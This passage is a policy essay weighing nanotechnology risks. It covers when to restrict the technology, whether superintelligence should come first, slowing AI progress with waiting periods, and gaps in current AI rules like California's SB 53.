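If wrongly restricting the technology and wrongly spreading it would be equally bad, the government should restrict it only if it probably favours attack. If wrongly spreading it would be 99 times worse, the government should restrict it if there is more than a 1% chance that it favours attack.

A weapon that kills millions makes *S* very large, but *R* could be large too. Umbrello and Baum weigh the likely effects of APM on wealth, the environment, war, surveillance, AI and space travel, without quantifying them. They tentatively find that the benefits outweigh the harms, mainly because cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might largely solve climate change. If they are right, needless restriction could also cause a catastrophe. Their case has weakened somewhat since 2018, because solar panels have become much cheaper without nanotechnology.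 They also say that the harms could outweigh the benefits if the risks from AI or terrorism turn out to be large.

Wrongly spreading the technology is harder to undo than wrongly restricting it, because a government can lift a restriction but cannot recall a design file that a million people have copied. But restriction can also do permanent damage. People die of diseases that a new medicine would have cured, and a country that obeys a ban may lose a war to one that cheats.

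The people who decide whether to develop or restrict nanotechnology may not be the ones who bear the consequences. A company that sells nanofactories keeps the profit, while the victims of an attack could live in a country that never allowed nanofactories. Needless restriction would hurt the poor and the sick most. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, says the chance to relieve poverty and disease "should not be relinquished lightly, particularly by those least affected".

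Governments can reduce both risks by starting with tight rules and loosening them as evidence comes in. Jacobstein points to the rules the US National Institutes of Health wrote in the 1970s for experiments that combine genes from different organisms. The institutes gradually relaxed the rules, and privately funded laboratories kept voluntarily submitting their plans for review. But biologists could test whether their experiments were dangerous, whereas a few years without incident in restricted nanofactories would not show that unrestricted ones were safe.

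### Which should come first, AI or nanotechnology

The order in which technologies arrive also affects the risk. Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in practically every field, should come before nanotechnology. If superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks either way. A superintelligence with good goals could then help prevent wars and terrorism that use nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and would still face the risks of AI afterwards.

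To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that each technology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if people face it without help. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If AI comes first and cuts the risk from nanotechnology by nine-tenths, to 1%, the total is 1 − (0.9 × 0.99), or about 11%.

Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care. His argument supports building it before nanotechnology better than it supports hurrying. If hurrying doubled the risk from AI to 20%, the total risk would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.99), or about 21%, which is higher than if nanotechnology came first. People could get the same order more safely by not rushing nanotechnology.

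Gubrud thought this order was the most dangerous one, largely because he imagined AI that hostile states would use to run their factories and armies. Bostrom instead had in mind a superintelligence that might have no rival. He expected it to develop nanotechnology quickly, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. If everyone trusted that superintelligence, such weapons might end the danger of nuclear war. But if one of several rival states controlled it, the others would have a strong reason to attack first.

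Umbrello and Baum reply that the argument for developing AI first depends on nanotechnology being harmful on balance without AI to guide it, which nobody has shown. They are only partly right. The argument requires only that nanotechnology carry a serious risk that AI could reduce, and a technology can carry such a risk while still doing more good than harm. But they do identify a drawback of waiting. Suppose that nanotechnology would lead to nuclear disarmament and so remove a 0.5% yearly risk of nuclear war. Waiting 20 years for AI would then add a risk of nuclear war of 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or about 10%, which is more than the 8 percentage points that the better order saved.

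Nanotechnology could also make AI more dangerous by making computers cheaper. With more computing power, AI might go from below human ability to far above it so quickly that its developers would have little time to correct its behaviour. Umbrello and Baum quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who for this reason wants advanced AI to come early relative to nanotechnology. They add that early nanotechnology might also help, because better sensors could reveal who was building AI carelessly.

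Bostrom later gave a more general reason for disliking fast progress in computer hardware, discussed in *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading notes on his book. Some risks, such as nuclear war, build up each year that the world stays in a dangerous condition. Others come from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that step is much riskier than waiting, so he would rather take it slowly. The notes also record the objection that people see no sign of civilisations elsewhere in the universe, and whatever has prevented them might make waiting more dangerous than he thinks.

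Transformative AI now looks very likely to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because AI is far ahead. Cheap computers from nanofactories are therefore unlikely to bring forward the first transformative AI, though they could make later AI much more powerful. Governments and developers can still influence how long the gap between the two technologies lasts and what people do during it.

### The case against hurrying nanotechnology

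In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin gives three reasons not to speed up nanotechnology. Its effects could be very good or very bad, and people can wait and learn more. Faster progress might also be hard to reverse, because visible progress attracts money and researchers, which then keep up the pace.

Waiting can be valuable even if nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad. Suppose it is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. Going ahead immediately has an expected value of zero. If researchers could first predict which it would do with 80% accuracy, and people went ahead only after a favourable answer, the expected value would be (0.5 × 0.8 × 100) − (0.5 × 0.2 × 100), or 30 units, minus any losses from the delay.

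This works only if people learn something from the research. Umbrello and Baum describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control while it is immature, but that is also when people know least about its effects. Much of the uncertainty about attack and defence depends on details that nobody can measure until somebody builds a factory, such as how fast it copies itself. Waiting is most useful if people spend the time on questions they can already study, such as how well sensors work and what rival governments would let inspectors see.

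Jacobstein worries more about the harm of holding back. Limits on research in open countries might not slow it elsewhere, and he mentions China's many trained scientists. But he argues mainly against restrictive rules. Snodin's advice is milder, since a government can decline to fund faster progress without banning anything.

Snodin also warns that research on the risks could speed up the technology's development. A detailed account of the quickest way to build a nanofactory would help anyone who wanted to build one, and discussing military uses could attract the wrong sponsors. He is not certain about any of this, and thinks people may one day correctly decide that faster progress would be good. He also says he is confused about how harmful some kinds of acceleration would be.

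### Measures that help under either answer

A government does not have to know which side nanotechnology favours if a measure helps in both cases:

| Measure | If nanotechnology favours attack | If it favours defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build detection and response first** | Limits the damage from attacks | Gives defenders their advantage from the start | Mobile defences can look like weapons |
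| **Screen AI help with dangerous designs** | Keeps skill from small groups | Costs little if the rules are narrow | Nobody has a list of dangerous designs |
| **Watch for technical warning signs** | Gives time to restrict access | Shows when to start building defences | A secret project could show few signs |
| **Limit weapons production, with inspection** | Slows an arms race | Reassures rivals | Factories may switch to weapons too quickly |
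| **Slow AI-run research** | Gives time for tests and treaties | Delays useful products, perhaps including defences | A short delay achieves little |

Early spending on detection is the safest choice, provided governments begin with equipment that cannot be used to attack anyone. Disease sensors and air filters would be useful even if nanotechnology proved impossible. IFP, an American think tank, makes a similar case for AI in general in *preparing for launch*. It argues that too few projects use AI to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and it is trying to work out which ones should come first.

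Jacobstein goes further and suggests deploying an artificial "immune system" before anyone misuses replicators. He admits that skilled attackers could turn the system against the people it protects. Fixed sensors do not have this problem, so they should be deployed well before machines that hunt replicators.

AI companies could also refuse to help with dangerous design work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the screening of DNA orders, in which firms check each order against known pathogens. Nanotechnology has no equivalent of known pathogens, and publishing a list of dangerous machines might give people ideas, so companies would have to screen designs by what they do. They could use Jacobstein's definition of an autonomous replicator, a device that contains both the machinery to build a copy of itself and the instructions for doing so. Companies could let their AI models help with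 medical devices or factory parts that lacked either the machinery or the instructions, but not with combining the two.

Such screening would mainly restrain small groups, because a powerful government can train its own AI. It also works badly for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards.

Watching for warning signs is the cheapest measure. Snodin suggests identifying the most important research groups and bottlenecks, and working out what people would do if they knew that nanotechnology was coming in ten years. In 2022, when the whole subject was getting at most about half of one full-time person's work, he wanted two or three people to be spending at least half their time on it within three years. Monitoring would be more useful to governments if they agreed in advance how to respond to each sign. For example, tools that reload themselves might lead to tests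 of defences, and a machine that made working parts for a copy of itself might lead to inspections.

Jacobstein gives another reason to limit weapons production, as Gubrud proposed, instead of banning the technology. A ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. Limits on nuclear weapons have partly worked because uranium is scarce, but nanofactories would use carbon, which is abundant. He thinks better sensors could make treaties easier to check, "at least when the verifiers are more advanced than the verified". That is also when the country being inspected has most reason to distrust the inspectors.

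### The Foresight Institute's guidelines

The nanotechnology field tried early on to regulate itself. The Foresight Institute began drafting guidelines at a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, whose participants included Drexler and Merkle. Later versions were scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rated their own compliance from 0 to 5.

A scorecard works only if people fill it in honestly and somebody cares about the result. Jacobstein expected professional norms to be the first safeguard and suggested stronger tools for later, including certified laboratories, unannounced inspections and compulsory insurance. Bill Joy, who had warned about replicators in *Wired*, proposed the insurance. Insurance would make developers pay for some of the risk they created, though no insurer could cover a global catastrophe.

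Jacobstein reports that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation made the guidelines difficult to get accepted. The guidelines' ban on free-living replicators is still worth adopting, because it would be useful whether nanotechnology favours attackers or defenders. The guidelines contain much less on the mass production of ordinary weapons, and the group did not endorse any particular treaty.

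### Slowing AI so that defences can keep up

All these measures take time, and faster AI progress may leave less of it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

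Under his proposed speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. If the trend between those two results continued, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and a two-year delay about a year.

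A four-month delay would not be enough for most defences against nanotechnology. In the earlier example of a weapon and a defence that start together, making design ten times faster left the defence 2.8 years late. A 126-day delay would close only about an eighth of that gap.

A lasting limit on how much AI speeds up design would help defenders more than a short wait. If AI made design only three times faster, the weapon and the defence would both take 9.3 years, and at any lower speed the defence would be ready first. These numbers are invented to illustrate the point. Amodei's wait does have one advantage for defenders, which is that it would apply only to building more AI, so researchers could keep using existing models to design defences.

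Other proposals would slow AI much more. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group has also discussed a rule allowing only AI trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

Somebody would have to check that companies were waiting. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new model. The company could then use the model only for safety tests until the waiting period ended, unless the auditor approved an emergency exception. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

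An auditor in one country cannot stop a rival abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary halt would fail because armies want the abilities that are supposed to trigger it, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless". This is a strong objection to a long pause, but a weaker one to a two-month wait, since a leading country could wait that long and keep most of its lead. A delay long enough to prepare for nanotechnology would need rivals to agree to it and let each other check compliance.

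In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei should not set the pace, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, so the objection supports having legislators set the limit, rather than having no limit. Legislators may not act soon, since Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic.

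### What existing rules cover

AI rules tend to list particular dangers, and nanotechnology is usually not among them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its definition of those risks covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that AI commits without human oversight, and AI that escapes its developer's control. The weapons clause would apply to a model that helped someone design a swarm of lethal machines only if the swarm counted as one of those four kinds of weapon.

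The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar list, but it also calls for developers to look for other risks on a comparable scale, which could include nanotechnology. The safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 had no separate category for nanotechnology. They mainly covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.

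Existing laws cover some of the possible products. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons apply however the poison or germ is made, so a nerve agent from a nanofactory would already be illegal, but a machine that killed mechanically might not be. Jacobstein mentions an analysis by law students that found weapons based on nanotechnology might fall outside existing treaties. He thinks governments could add particular weapons to those treaties but should not add the factories, which are more like a chemical industry than a chemical weapon. Umbrello and Baum suggest new treaties modelled on the talks about autonomous weapons, which began in 2014 and have not yet produced a treaty.

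Medical regulators would probably block some replicators without any new law. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle doubt that the US Food and Drug Administration would ever approve for general use a non-biological device that could copy itself inside a patient.

The simplest fix for the AI rules would be to define dangerous weapons by the harm they can do, whatever they are made of. SB 53 already counts only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so legislators could keep that threshold and widen the list of weapons. Companies would find a broader definition harder to test against, because they have test questions about viruses but none about machines nobody has built. Until such tests exist, companies could at least have specialists review requests for help with self-copying machinery or removing the controls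 on a nanofactory.
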